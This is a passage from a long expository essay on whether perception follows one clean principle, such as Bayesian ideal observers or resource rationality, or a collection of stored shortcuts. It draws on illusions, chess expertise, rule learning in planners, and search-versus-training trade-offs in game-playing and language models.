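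Later experiments have given conflicting results on the reversal. Sotiropoulos and colleagues tested six people over five days and found no clear case of it, but the slowing effect weakened with speed for faint gratings and strengthened with speed for stronger ones. A single prior cannot produce both trends. The ratio model alone could not account for the data either, but adding its channels to the Bayesian model improved the fit.

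In *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, Hassan and Hammett (2015) found the reversal in five people. In bright light, low-contrast gratings looked slower up to 8 Hz and faster at 16 Hz. In light a tenth as bright, the slowing had already disappeared at 8 Hz. The ratio model predicts this shift if dim light weakens the slow channel more than the fast one, and that assumption fits what is known about cells in the retina. Hassan and Hammett also questioned whether low contrast makes speed harder to judge, as the Bayesian explanation requires. Their observers told speeds apart about equally well at both contrasts, although five people are too few to show no difference.

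In the conference poster *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026) did find that when people compared a faint grating with a strong one, their judgements were less precise if the experimenters varied the faint one's speed. They attribute this to a response that rises less steeply with speed at low contrast, rather than to extra noise. But the formula above also gives a less steep rise at low contrast, because E / (E + r) is smaller for a faint grating, so this result may not count against the slow prior.

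A better test makes motion harder to judge without changing the contrast. If the brain prefers slow speeds whenever the evidence is poor, objects should still look slower. Rideaux and Welchman ran such a test in *But Still It Moves* (2020), and argue that the brain has instead learned an association between contrast and speed. The prior for slow speeds is also supposed to make an object look slower when the eyes follow it than when they stay still, because following makes the measurement less precise. *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect* (2025) reports no large difference in perceived speed between the two conditions in a study of 50 people.

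Fog is another difficult case. Weiss and colleagues thought the effect of contrast might explain why drivers speed up in fog. But real fog hides distant things more than near ones. *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012) reports that people overestimate their speed in these conditions and drive more slowly, whereas they underestimate it when the whole scene loses contrast evenly.

### Whether anything could count against it

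A Bayesian can save the model by changing the prior. In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) inferred the prior and the noise from each observer's judgements instead of assuming them. Hassan and Hammett point out that Stocker and Simoncelli also said they could fit a reversal "with a prior that increases at high speeds". That would keep Bayes' rule but give up the assumption that faster motion is always less likely, which had made the theory informative.

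In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised many Bayesian models for neglecting both the mechanisms of the mind and the actual statistics of the environment. They wanted researchers to keep using Bayesian models but tie them to both. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that a good fit is weak evidence, because researchers can choose the prior, the likelihood and the loss function after seeing the data. They added that non-Bayesian models often predict the same behaviour.

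Griffiths, Chater, Norris (who proposed the word-reading theory) and Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis in 2012. They distinguished the Bayesian framework from the models people build with it, arguing that an experiment can refute a particular model but not the framework, just as it can't refute a programming language. They also said that the models are meant to help researchers find out what knowledge and assumptions would make sense of people's behaviour, not to prove that people are optimal.

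The distinction is sound, but it means that one model's success lends little support to another. The sight-and-touch experiment tested a model with no adjustable parameters. If the reversal is real, the 2002 slow-speed estimator is wrong about fast gratings, but a version that allows any prior is harder to refute.

Researchers can reduce this freedom by measuring the model's components separately. The 2002 estimator fitted the numerical effect of contrast on perceived speed poorly. Another group then used a separate task to measure how strong each contrast looked to each person, and with those values the predictions broadly agreed with the data. Weiss and colleagues also proposed testing whether people who see faint gratings as especially slow make especially large errors about direction, as the model predicts they should. Researchers could not pass this test by adjusting the parameter for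 each illusion. Inferring a prior from behaviour alone is less reliable. The method in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* (2023) recovers known priors from simulated observers, but its accuracy depends on the set of curves used to build the prior.

Zhang and Stocker (2022), in *Prior Expectations in Visual Speed Perception Predict Encoding Characteristics of Neurons*, acknowledge that the Bayesian account of speed perception is hard to validate because it is so flexible. They add the principle of efficient coding, which holds that the brain measures most precisely the speeds it encounters most often. The prior then also constrains the measurement noise, so researchers can no longer choose the two independently. The model fits both people's judgements of speed and the tuning of neurons in MT, a brain area that responds to motion. The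 neural data provide a further test, because a prior that fit the judgements could still have failed to predict the tuning.

In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many tasks in which people perform below the optimum. For example, when one answer is more likely or better rewarded, people usually shift towards it less than they should. Rahnev and Denison advised researchers to stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead model what observers actually do, treating the likelihood, prior, costs and decision rule as assumptions to test. This makes for better science, but if every task needs its own corrections, the full account will be long, with Bayes' rule serving as its notation.

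### Best for what purpose

An observer can be ideal only for a particular purpose. Hoffman and Singh object that Marr and most of his successors took the purpose of human vision to be a true description of the world, whereas natural selection rewards fitness. Fitness depends on the animal and its needs, so a steak is valuable to a hungry tiger but not to a cow or to a well-fed tiger looking for a mate. They report that in simulated evolutionary contests, perceivers tuned to fitness routinely beat those tuned to truth. They keep the Bayesian mathematics but reinterpret it as a calculation of expected fitness, so the modeller must also choose what counts as fitness.

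Marr's own theory may not need this kind of defence. In *Optimization and simplicity*, Gilman (1996) considers the charge that Marr wrongly assumed the brain to be optimal, and answers that his theory is not purely an optimising one. Marr's account of stereo vision supports this answer, because it requires a match in which each mark has one depth and depth varies smoothly, without proving that a system using these rules would outperform every other. A Type 1 theory has to state what a system computes and why, and the reason can be that the result is good enough. Evidence of suboptimal perception therefore counts against ideal-observer theories but does not rule out other clean theories.

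### When thinking has a price

The ideal observer pays nothing for its calculations. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), add the price. Among the procedures that a brain could run, they look for the one with the highest value of

expected benefit of the result − cost of the computation

A heuristic can be optimal when accuracy is weighed against the time spent thinking. People who estimate an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have just heard and adjust it too little. If each adjustment takes time and improves the estimate by less than the one before, stopping early can be the best policy.

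Suppose someone chooses between two answers by imagining a fixed number of cases and going with the majority. Each case independently favours the right answer with probability 0.7, and a right answer is worth 1. The table shows the benefit minus the total penalty for imagining the cases, for three values of the penalty per case.

| Cases imagined | Chance of being right | Price 0.05 | Price 0.03 | Price 0.02 |
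|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.694 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.524 | 0.664 | 0.734 |

At the highest price, one case is best, even though the chooser is wrong 30% of the time. At the middle price, three cases are best, and at the lowest price, five.

This could reconcile the two sides. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, who described perception as a bag of shortcuts, could be right about the brain's procedures while Lieder and Griffiths are right about why it has them. But to derive the shortcuts from the principle, a researcher also needs to know the environment, the procedures available to the brain, and the time and other resources each one takes, just as the shop assistant's learning rule reproduced her habits only when it was given ten years of customers.

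The theory is also harder to refute because researchers can infer the penalty for considering each extra case from the behaviour they are trying to explain. If someone relies on one case, a researcher can infer a penalty of 0.05, and if someone relies on five, a penalty of 0.02. Lieder and Griffiths recommend comparing a model with behaviour, revising its assumptions about penalties and procedures, and trying again. That is normal in science, but a modeller who revises often enough can make almost any behaviour look rational.

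Some behaviour would still be hard to justify, such as settling on two cases in this example. If the second case disagrees with the first, the person has to guess, so the chance of being right stays at 0.7 while the effort doubles. An experimenter can also make thinking harder with a deadline or a second task, and predict in advance how much less of it people will do. To make that prediction as exact as the one for sight and touch, the experimenter would have to measure the effort of a single mental step, which is much harder than measuring how well someone judges the height of a bar.

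## The case that perception is a collection of shortcuts

V. S. Ramachandran studied many of the same illusions as the Bayesians and concluded that no single calculation produced them. He thought natural selection had given the visual system a stock of rules of thumb and kept each one because it worked, however inelegant it was. Psychologists call this the "bag of tricks" theory. Ramachandran (1992), in *Neural Basis of Motion Perception*, proposed that vision solves any given problem, such as working out how something is moving, with "multiple parallel heuristics" instead of one sophisticated algorithm. He thought this helped animals cope with noisy and camouflaged scenes.

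Several crude methods together could be more accurate than one exact method. Suppose an exact method is right 99 per cent of the time in clear scenes but can only guess between two answers in the quarter of scenes that are noisy or camouflaged, so that it is right about 87 per cent of the time overall. Three crude cues that are each right 80 per cent of the time in any scene do better if the animal goes with the majority, because at least two of them are right about 90 per cent of the time. This works only if the cues fail independently. If all three fail in the same scenes, the majority is no better than a single cue.

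An ideal observer would also combine cues, as people do with sight and touch, so the use of several cues doesn't favour either theory. A percept that no sensible combination of cues could produce would be better evidence for separate tricks, and one of Ramachandran's demonstrations comes close. He superimposed a few black dots on a yellow square, against a grey background of the same brightness. When the dots moved, the square seemed to move with them, an effect he named motion capture. According to *Visual Perception of Surfaces* (Ramachandran, 1987), the visual system extracts a signal from a few conspicuous features and "blindly" attributes it to the rest of the surface.

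When the dots streamed steadily across the square, the square seemed to move a short distance and then jump back. Ramachandran's explanation is that the dots make the brain's motion system signal that the square is moving, while a separate position system still registers that it is where it was. A simple estimator that continually weighed the two signals should settle on a compromise, such as a square displaced slightly in the direction of the dots, rather than produce a drift and a jump. A more elaborate estimator might reproduce the jump, but two poorly coordinated processes are the more natural explanation.

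Marvin Minsky, a founder of the MIT laboratory where Marr worked, took a similar view of the whole mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he argued that intelligence comes from many different methods rather than from one good principle. He later gave the example of judging distance. Every method fails somewhere, but people have so many that they seldom all fail at once. Minsky also expected a mind to switch methods when one got stuck, which makes his view hard to test. Weiss and colleagues raised the same problem about switching between rules of motion.

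### What evolution makes likely

In 1977, the French biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer who uses whatever is at hand, rather than an engineer who follows a plan. Selection has to build new abilities from existing parts, and it will keep a shortcut that works even if a better method is possible. For example, dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Edge's *Selection and Perception* describes how this worked well until people began to spill oil, which polarises light more strongly than water does and attracts dragonflies to their deaths. Mayflies make a similar mistake and lay their eggs on asphalt roads.

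Marr accepted that evolution had added abilities to vision one at a time. In *Vision*, he argued that a system whose parts all depend on one another is very hard to improve, because changing one part upsets the others, so evolution would do better with nearly independent modules. This favoured his own approach, since each module might have a clean theory, as he believed stereo vision did. A history of piecemeal additions therefore suggests that vision as a whole has a long description, but any one part could still have a short one.

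Tinkering can also produce simple results. Bumblebees choose flowers as if they had calculated the average and the variability of the nectar in each kind. Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski, in *A Critique of Pure Vision*, describe a model by Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski that makes no such calculation. In outline, the model corrects its prediction for a colour of flower after each visit:

new prediction = old prediction + rate × (nectar received − old prediction)

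If the model bee expects 2 units of nectar from a blue flower and receives 3, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its next prediction to 2.1. The model uses these predictions to choose flowers and reproduces a wide range of real bees' preferences, including their aversion to risk. Churchland and colleagues call its organisation "dumb", and mean this as praise. If bees do work this way, evolution produced a rule as short as most clean theories.

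Simplicity may be a poor guide to how evolved mechanisms work. Gilman (1994), in *Simplicity, Cognition and Adaptation*, takes up the suggestion that Marr was wrong in his basic approach to vision, not just about particular mechanisms. A preference for simple theories could be an error of that kind, because evolution modifies existing parts and leaves oddities that nobody would predict by assuming an economical design. But short theories have an advantage that doesn't depend on how brains evolved. Someone who can add a new rule for every awkward result can fit twenty results with twenty rules and still be unable to predict the next one. It is fair to ask for independent evidence for each extra rule, but not to assume that the theory with the fewest rules is true.

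Ramachandran opened his 1987 paper with Francis Crick's remark that "Natural Selection is more ingenious than we are". Crick meant that researchers need to look at actual brain structures, because they are unlikely to guess what selection has achieved. This is good advice for both sides, since selection may also have found clean solutions that nobody has thought of.

### What the illusions rule out

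Churchland and colleagues attack a view of vision that they call "pure vision", which they admit is a caricature but think Marr's approach resembles closely. It consists of three beliefs:

- Vision builds a detailed model of the whole scene.
- It does so in stages, from simple features to whole objects.
- Later stages depend on earlier ones, but not the other way round.

Experiments on reading count against the first belief. A computer tracked people's eyes and replaced the text outside a small window around the point of gaze with junk. With a window of 17 or 18 characters, most of them to the right of the gaze, people read as well as with the whole line visible. They didn't notice the junk even when they knew it was there. For readers of Hebrew, the window extends mostly to the left. These results suggest that people take in only a little at each glance, which is a problem for Marr's claim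 about the purpose of vision. They don't rule out a different clean theory, since "take in what the next step requires" is also a short statement of a task.

Several illusions count against the third belief. In one display, two dots at opposite corners of an invisible square alternate with two dots at the other corners, and viewers are equally likely to see horizontal or vertical motion. When the screen contains several of these groups, viewers see them all move the same way. If six groups were independent, that would happen only once in 32 showings on average. In another display, four black Pac-Man shapes appear on the left and then four on the right. Viewers see an opaque square sliding back and forth over black disks, and never see Pac-Men opening and closing their mouths. When the experimenters added a grid of stationary dots, the dots inside the imaginary square seemed to move with it.

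Churchland and colleagues conclude that the brain doesn't match features from one moment to the next using local information alone. That seems right, but an ideal observer wouldn't either. If neighbouring objects usually move together, six groups moving the same way are much more probable than six groups with a mixture of motions, and one sliding square is more probable than several shapes that happen to change at the same time.

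In the hollow-mask illusion, people who look at the inside of a mask from a distance see an ordinary face bulging towards them. In an unpublished experiment that Churchland and colleagues describe, people backed away from two hollow masks, one upright and one upside down. At half a metre, both looked hollow. At about 1 metre, the upright mask usually seemed to bulge outwards, but the upside-down one still looked hollow until people were 1.5 to 2 metres away. Churchland and colleagues take this as evidence that recognising a face affects the supposedly earlier process of working out shape from shading.

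An ideal observer could also mistake a hollow mask for a normal face at similar distances. Disparity, which reveals that the mask is hollow, is only a quarter as large at 1 metre as at half a metre, and it keeps shrinking as people back away. A strong expectation that faces bulge outwards would therefore outweigh this evidence at a shorter distance than a weaker expectation that objects do, and an upside-down mask may trigger only the weaker one. A single rule for weighing evidence against expectation could therefore explain how people see both upright and upside-down masks. Richard Gregory's *Knowledge in perception and illusion* cautions that illusions are evidence of the rules of vision only once researchers have explained and classified them.

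Feedback from later stages to earlier ones is compatible with a clean theory. The word-reading model has such feedback, and networks of that general kind can carry out Bayesian inference. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, Pylyshyn gave a different defence of an independent early stage. He argued that apparent outside influences act either before it, by directing attention, or after it, when people decide what they have seen. A display from Ramachandran's laboratory fits the claim about attention. Two sets of spots moved in opposite directions, and a lone spot that only blinked seemed to move with whichever set the viewer attended to.

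Marr and Poggio's theory of stereo vision has more serious problems. Ramachandran made pairs of striped pictures in which the stripes were in the same place for both eyes, so the uniqueness and continuity rules would put them all on a single flat surface. Only an illusory square, which viewers inferred from gaps in some black disks, was at a different depth. Yet viewers saw a striped square standing well in front of the background. Churchland and colleagues also point out that random-dot patterns are very unlike ordinary scenes. The two rules may still be correct but incomplete, because people seem to work out which surfaces are present while they are matching the marks.

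### Perception as a ranking of past experience

Purves, Morgenstern and Wojtach (2015), in *Perception and Reality*, reject both Marr's account and the Bayesian one. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on both how brightly the surface is lit and how much light it reflects. A reading of 40 units could come from a surface that reflects 40 per cent of 100 units, or from a paler one that reflects 80 per cent of 50. Because the image doesn't distinguish between these cases, they argue that the goal of vision can't be to recover the true properties of things. On their theory, percepts reflect how often patterns have occurred in images and how useful the resulting behaviour has been, both over evolution and within a lifetime.

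In a familiar illusion, two identical grey squares look different when one has a dark surround and the other a light one. Suppose the first is brighter than 80 per cent of the patches people have encountered in dark surrounds, while the second is brighter than only 30 per cent of those in light surrounds. The first ranks higher, so it should look lighter, as it does.

Like the account of the shop assistant's habits, this theory relies on accumulated experience, but it applies a single principle to a huge record of past cases rather than using a collection of separate tricks.

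Purves and colleagues acknowledge that people perform close to the Bayesian optimum in many experiments, including the one on sight and touch. They object that a visual system would have to derive its priors from facts about surfaces and lighting that it has no access to. But an animal doesn't need to measure those facts. If animals that behave as though light comes from above survive more often, selection can build in that expectation through the same feedback that is supposed to set the rankings. The ambiguity of images shows that vision needs assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are about the world or only about images.

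### What engineers found

In *Vision Reanimated*, Edelman (1995) uses "bag of tricks" for the unprincipled computer vision that Marr and Poggio had wanted to replace. He argues that the more successful systems of his time also used tricks, and that these resembled biological vision more than Marr's programme did. One method recognised an object by how much of each colour it contained, ignoring where the colours were. Bartlett Mel extended it to other features, such as contrast. After training on 12 to 36 views of each of 100 objects, his system identified 97 per cent of 600 new views, compared with 1 per cent by guessing. It tended to confuse books with other books or with cereal boxes.

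Like today's neural networks, Mel's system shows that a machine can recognise objects without first reconstructing their shapes. It is weaker evidence that perception relies on a long list of rules, because counting features and comparing the counts is a short procedure. A machine's success also can't establish how brains recognise objects.

Edelman (2012), in *Vision, reanimated and reimagined*, argues that vision has many goals, each of which may need its own representations and procedures. Even a complete list of the objects in a room wouldn't help someone looking for "something to swat a fly with". But he also describes a case in which apparent tricks turned out to have a common form. Theories of stereo matching relied on assumptions that seemed arbitrary, such as the continuity rule. Poggio and others later treated these as part of a general method, which in the case of stereo chooses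 the surface that minimises

misfit to the images + λ × roughness of the surface

where λ determines how much smoothness matters. The slow-speed estimator has the same form, with a penalty for speed instead of roughness.

The general method doesn't supply the penalty, so researchers still have to find out which assumption vision makes in each case. Ramachandran was trying to do this too. In the summary of his article *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, the tricks of vision are said to reflect built-in knowledge of the physical world. Gene Stoner, Thomas Albright and Ramachandran found an example when they laid one moving grating over another. People saw the gratings slide over each other when the brightness of the crossings matched what transparent sheets would produce, and could otherwise see a single moving pattern. Ramachandran suggested that the motion system has tacit knowledge of the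 physics of transparency, which is the kind of reason Marr expected a clean theory to give.

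## Why a system may store rules it could have worked out

Ramachandran attributed the tricks of vision to the way evolution works. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on computer vision at the University of Sussex, argued that even a well-designed perceiver would need many of them. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (1978), he pointed out that a perceiver who works everything out from general principles has to search through many possible interpretations, but can skip much of the search by remembering common patterns. It might therefore be rational to store "a very large number of really quite redundant concepts".

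His example was reading capital letters made of straight bars. Suppose a reader finds a vertical bar with a horizontal bar growing to the left from its middle. Knowing only how bars can join, the reader would have to consider many ways of continuing the figure. But if the reader has also stored the common fragments of letters, they can immediately infer that this is the right-hand side of an H and look for another vertical bar at the left end of the horizontal one. The reader could have reached the same conclusion by going through the alphabet, so the stored fragment is a redundant rule. Its mirror image would be less useful, because E, F and H all have a bar growing to the right from the middle of an upright.

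Such shortcuts are worth storing only in what Sloman called a "cognitively friendly" world, where things fall into distinct clusters and the input is therefore redundant. A bat is in some ways halfway between a mouse and a bird, but most of the other animals one could imagine between them don't exist, so a glimpse of a few features is often enough to identify an animal. If all the intermediate animals existed, a stored pattern would seldom be enough to identify one.

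### Reading EXIT from scattered dots

Sloman built a program called POPEYE with David Owen, Geoffrey Hinton and Frank O'Gorman. It looked for words in pictures of black dots on a grid. The letters could overlap, some dots were missing and others were there by chance. One picture showed the word EXIT, which people read easily, although any small part of it is ambiguous when seen through a hole in a sheet of paper.

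The program's task was circular, because deciding which dots belonged together depended on what lines they formed, and finding those lines depended on how the dots were grouped. POPEYE started by sampling the picture until it found a few stretches of dots that clearly formed lines. It then looked near those lines for weaker evidence that would have meant little elsewhere. A pair of parallel lines suggested a bar, several connected bars suggested a letter, and several letters suggested a word.

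Information also flowed back down. If the program had found E, X and T with something unclear before the T, it could use its list of words to guess that the unclear letter was an I. It could then infer where a bar and its edges should be, which dots to group together, and even that some dots were missing. Because it could stop examining details as soon as it had a plausible word, it sometimes made mistakes that further processing would have exposed. Sloman compared this to greeting someone in the street and realising a moment later that it was a stranger.

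Sloman saw that extra knowledge could also do harm, because a program familiar with some other set of shapes might find more of those shapes in the EXIT picture and waste time on them. Knowing which fragments never occur in letters was also useful, since finding one meant the program had linked the wrong dots. Sloman never published a full description of POPEYE, and in his chapter he explains its strategies without measuring how much searching they saved.

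### What it costs to look something up

A made-up case shows when storage pays. Suppose an interpretation takes eight steps, with three choices at each. Trying every combination costs 3⁸, or 6,561, trials. Now suppose the perceiver has stored N patterns. In 80 per cent of scenes one of them fits and settles four of the steps, which leaves 3⁴, or 81, combinations. In the other scenes none fits, and the perceiver has to do the full search. If checking each pattern costs one trial, the average cost is

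N + 0.8 × 81 + 0.2 × 6,561 = N + 1,377

This is less than 6,561 only while N is below 5,184. If a pattern fits only 5 per cent of the time, the limit falls to 324.

The limit applies only if the perceiver checks the patterns one by one. If it arranges them, like words in a dictionary, so that each check rules out half of those remaining, it can find the right one among 100,000 in 17 checks.

| Patterns stored | Average cost, checking one by one | Average cost with an index |
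|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,477 | 1,384 |
| 1,000 | 2,377 | 1,387 |
| 5,184 | 6,561 | 1,390 |
| 100,000 | 101,377 | 1,394 |

An index also makes rare patterns worth keeping. Most of the 1,377 trials come from scenes that no pattern fits. Suppose it takes 50,000 patterns to cover 95 per cent of scenes. Checking them one by one would bring the average to 50,405 trials, but an index would bring it to 421. Parallel hardware has a similar effect, because it saves time by using more space. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, all 1,179 word nodes receive signals from the letters at once, so a larger vocabulary needs more nodes but not more time.

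A defender of clean theories could reply that the perceiver should search more cleverly instead. Waltz's program for line drawings, which Marr admired, began with the possible interpretations of each junction and deleted any that was inconsistent with every possible interpretation of a neighbouring junction. If checks like these removed one of the three choices at every step, the full search would take only 2⁸, or 256, trials, and storing patterns one by one would be worthwhile only if there were fewer than 192. But Waltz's program needed a stored list of junctions, and it worked on perfectly connected drawings, whereas POPEYE's pictures were full of gaps.

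### Ready-made phrases

Sloman compared his stored fragments to stock phrases in language. Becker (1975), in *The Phrasal Lexicon*, suspected that people speak mostly by combining pieces of text they have heard before. In his account, a speaker first retrieves a few patterns that can express most of what they want to say, such as "A gave B a song and dance about C". The speaker then fills in the blanks, adjusts the grammar and makes up new wording for the rest. Becker guessed that adapting old phrases and generating new material were about equally important.

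He estimated the size of the store from a phrase dictionary with 25,000 entries. He recognised about half of them, or 12,500. About half of the phrases he could think of were missing from the dictionary, which suggested that the 12,500 were only half of what he knew. His total would then be about 25,000 phrases, roughly as many as the single words he knew.

Speakers have to store some of these phrases. Nobody could work out from "for" and "good" that "for good" means forever, just as the shop assistant has to learn the price of a bun. They could work out others from the words and the grammar. Becker expected linguists to say this about the patterns in his own opening sentence, and replied that he was also familiar with the patterns themselves, but his only evidence was introspection. Inbal Arnon and Neal Snider found better evidence in 2010. They showed that people recognise common four-word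 phrases, such as "don't have to worry", faster than rarer ones made of equally common parts, such as "don't have to wait". People must therefore keep some record of how often they meet phrases they could have built from scratch, though not necessarily a separate entry for each phrase.

A list of 25,000 phrases is inelegant, but the reason for keeping it can be simple, such as saving time. Becker's evidence therefore doesn't fully support the half-joking principle he ended with, that "elegance and truth are inversely related".

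### Chess players' chunks

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether chess players store patterns. They showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost this advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember a position as a few familiar groups, or chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation to estimate that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks.

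In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon weakened the contrast slightly when they combined the results of many such experiments and found that stronger players have a small advantage even with random positions. That still fits the theory, since a large store of patterns will include a few that turn up by chance. A bigger gap in the argument is that rebuilding a position is different from choosing a move. Bruce Burns addressed this in 2004 by comparing players' results in ordinary chess with their results in blitz, which leaves little time to look ahead. Differences in blitz performance accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in ordinary skill. This suggests that slow calculation explains rather little of the difference between players, though it doesn't completely separate recognition from search, because masters may also search faster.

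### Planners that learned too much

A program called PRODIGY provided a more direct test, because its designers knew that its stored rules were redundant. After solving a planning problem, PRODIGY worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed and turned the explanation into a rule to guide later searches. It derived these rules from knowledge it already had, so their main benefit could only be to save time. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) stated that, over many problems, a rule has to save more time than the program spends testing whether it applies. *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (Minton, 1988) warned that rules learned in this way may fail this condition, so a planner can become slower even when all the rules it learns are true and relevant. Researchers call this the utility problem. Minton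 had PRODIGY estimate how much time each rule saved and how much time was spent testing it.

*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes two forms of the problem. A single rule can be so complicated that testing it takes longer than the search it was meant to replace, or thousands of rules that are each quick to test can together take a long time. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a system that decides which rules to keep, adds that a rule's value depends on the planner it is added to. In the made-up case above, a pattern that covers the usual 80 per cent of scenes saves thousands of trials. A second pattern that covers the same scenes in the same way saves no further trials but still has to be checked.

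Selective learning avoids the slowdown by keeping the store small. Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, tried to keep a large store fast by improving the index. He took seven programs written by various people for tasks such as scheduling, let each learn at least 100,000 rules, and timed them on test problems before and after. He did this with Rete, then one of the best methods for finding the rules that apply, and again with his own improved version. The table gives each program's time after learning as a multiple of its time before.

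| Program | Purpose of learning | With Rete | With the improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | speed | 2.0 | 0.23 |
| Dispatcher | speed | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Merle | speed | 10.6 | 0.65 |
| Sched | speed | 16.1 | 0.77 |
| Radar | accuracy | 39.9 | 4.7 |
| SCA-Fixed | accuracy | 49.0 | 1.2 |
| SCA-Random | accuracy | 39.8 | 2.1 |

Learning slowed down all seven programs with Rete, but with the improved method it sped up the four that were meant to get faster by learning. Assembler had the easiest test, because its test problems came from the set it had trained on. Testing it this way suited its purpose, which was to plan the assembly of many identical circuit boards.

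The improvement came from avoiding useless checks. Each rule has several conditions, and Rete passed new facts to rules that could not apply because nothing matched another of their conditions. Doorenbos disconnected the affected parts of those rules until something matched the unmet condition.

Even so, Doorenbos couldn't make every large set of rules fast to use. The two SCA programs learned the same kinds of rules about the same kinds of facts, but all the rules in SCA-Fixed tested the same features, while each rule in SCA-Random tested a random selection. With the improved method, the time needed to find the right rules kept growing with the number of rules in SCA-Random but not in SCA-Fixed. He conjectured that no method can guarantee fast matching for arbitrary rules, even very simple ones. If he was right, a system that checks its rules one after another can use a huge number of them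 quickly only if the rules themselves have some regularity. A brain that can check enough rules in parallel may partly escape this limit.

### How much search does training replace?

Researchers can measure the exchange between storing results and working them out in board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learns a game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search uses the suggestions to look ahead. The search plays better than the network alone, so training adjusts the network towards what the search found. The network in effect stores some of the results of past searches.

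Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks in this way to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He then varied how many positions the trained players could search at each move on a 9 × 9 board, from 1 to 512. A player with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the computing per move to play equally well, until its search was down to the minimum of one position.

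Jones had expected that gaining strength through training would take much more compute than gaining it through search. He explained the trade-off between them by saying that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all the positions that might come up. Extra training therefore saves compute overall only if the player will make many moves. If the original training used compute T and each move used m, ten times as much training uses an extra 9T and saves fourteen-fifteenths of m on every move. The savings match the extra training compute after about 9.6 × T/m moves. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves, that is about 9.6 million moves.

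The effect of search in these experiments is very regular. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that a smooth curve accurately predicted how one of Jones's networks would improve with larger searches, each extra position requiring about four million arithmetic operations. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), by Neumann and Gros, reports a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. But the rate of ten to fifteen comes from one game on a small board, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for reading or vision.

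Jones also wondered whether playing strength would jump at some point, which might mean that a network had discovered a key insight, but it rose smoothly. He found that a player with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number for each unit of computing and the highest number won. Jones suggested that the size of a player's pool of strategies might determine its skill at Hex, but admitted that the match could be a coincidence. A smooth rise could also come from many small insights, so neither result shows that the networks contain long lists of rules.

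Chess networks can play very well without explicit search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a network with 270 million weights. It was trained to predict how Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, judged the available moves in positions from ten million games, about 15 billion judgements in all. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess. Stockfish had still done the searching in advance, to produce the judgements used in training. But the network can't have been looking up whole positions, because most positions in the middle of a new game are ones it has never seen.

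The network sometimes failed to finish winning games because it evaluated each position separately and rated many moves as equally good. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the moves in some of these cases. A network that people run "without search" may still look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined another chess network, from the Leela project. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

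### Longer thinking and larger memories

Reasoning models are language models that learn to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They shift the balance back towards search because they use more computing on each question. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek passed some of the benefit on to smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions produced with its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for a model of the same size trained by trial and error. The smaller models still wrote out long solutions, so they had stored a way of searching rather than just a set of answers.

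Kevin Lin and colleagues tested Sloman's condition more directly in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), although they were not writing about him. They gave a model the background to a problem before asking the question, and let it work out what might be useful. Once the question arrived, the model could reach the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation. When several questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. The preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background, as Sloman's argument about friendly worlds implies.

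In January 2026, researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University built something like Becker's phrasal lexicon into a language model. Their paper, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describes a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of words, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct familiar phrases through calculation. For a fixed total size, a mixture of table and ordinary network worked better than either extreme. The table improved performance on tests of reasoning as well as factual knowledge. The researchers think this is because it frees the early layers of the network for other work.

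In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found tasks on which models gave worse answers when they reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. The illustration with 6,561 trials assumes that a full search always finds the right answer. Longer reasoning doesn't always do so for these models, so a stored answer can sometimes be more accurate as well as quicker.

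### Sloman's reply to Marr

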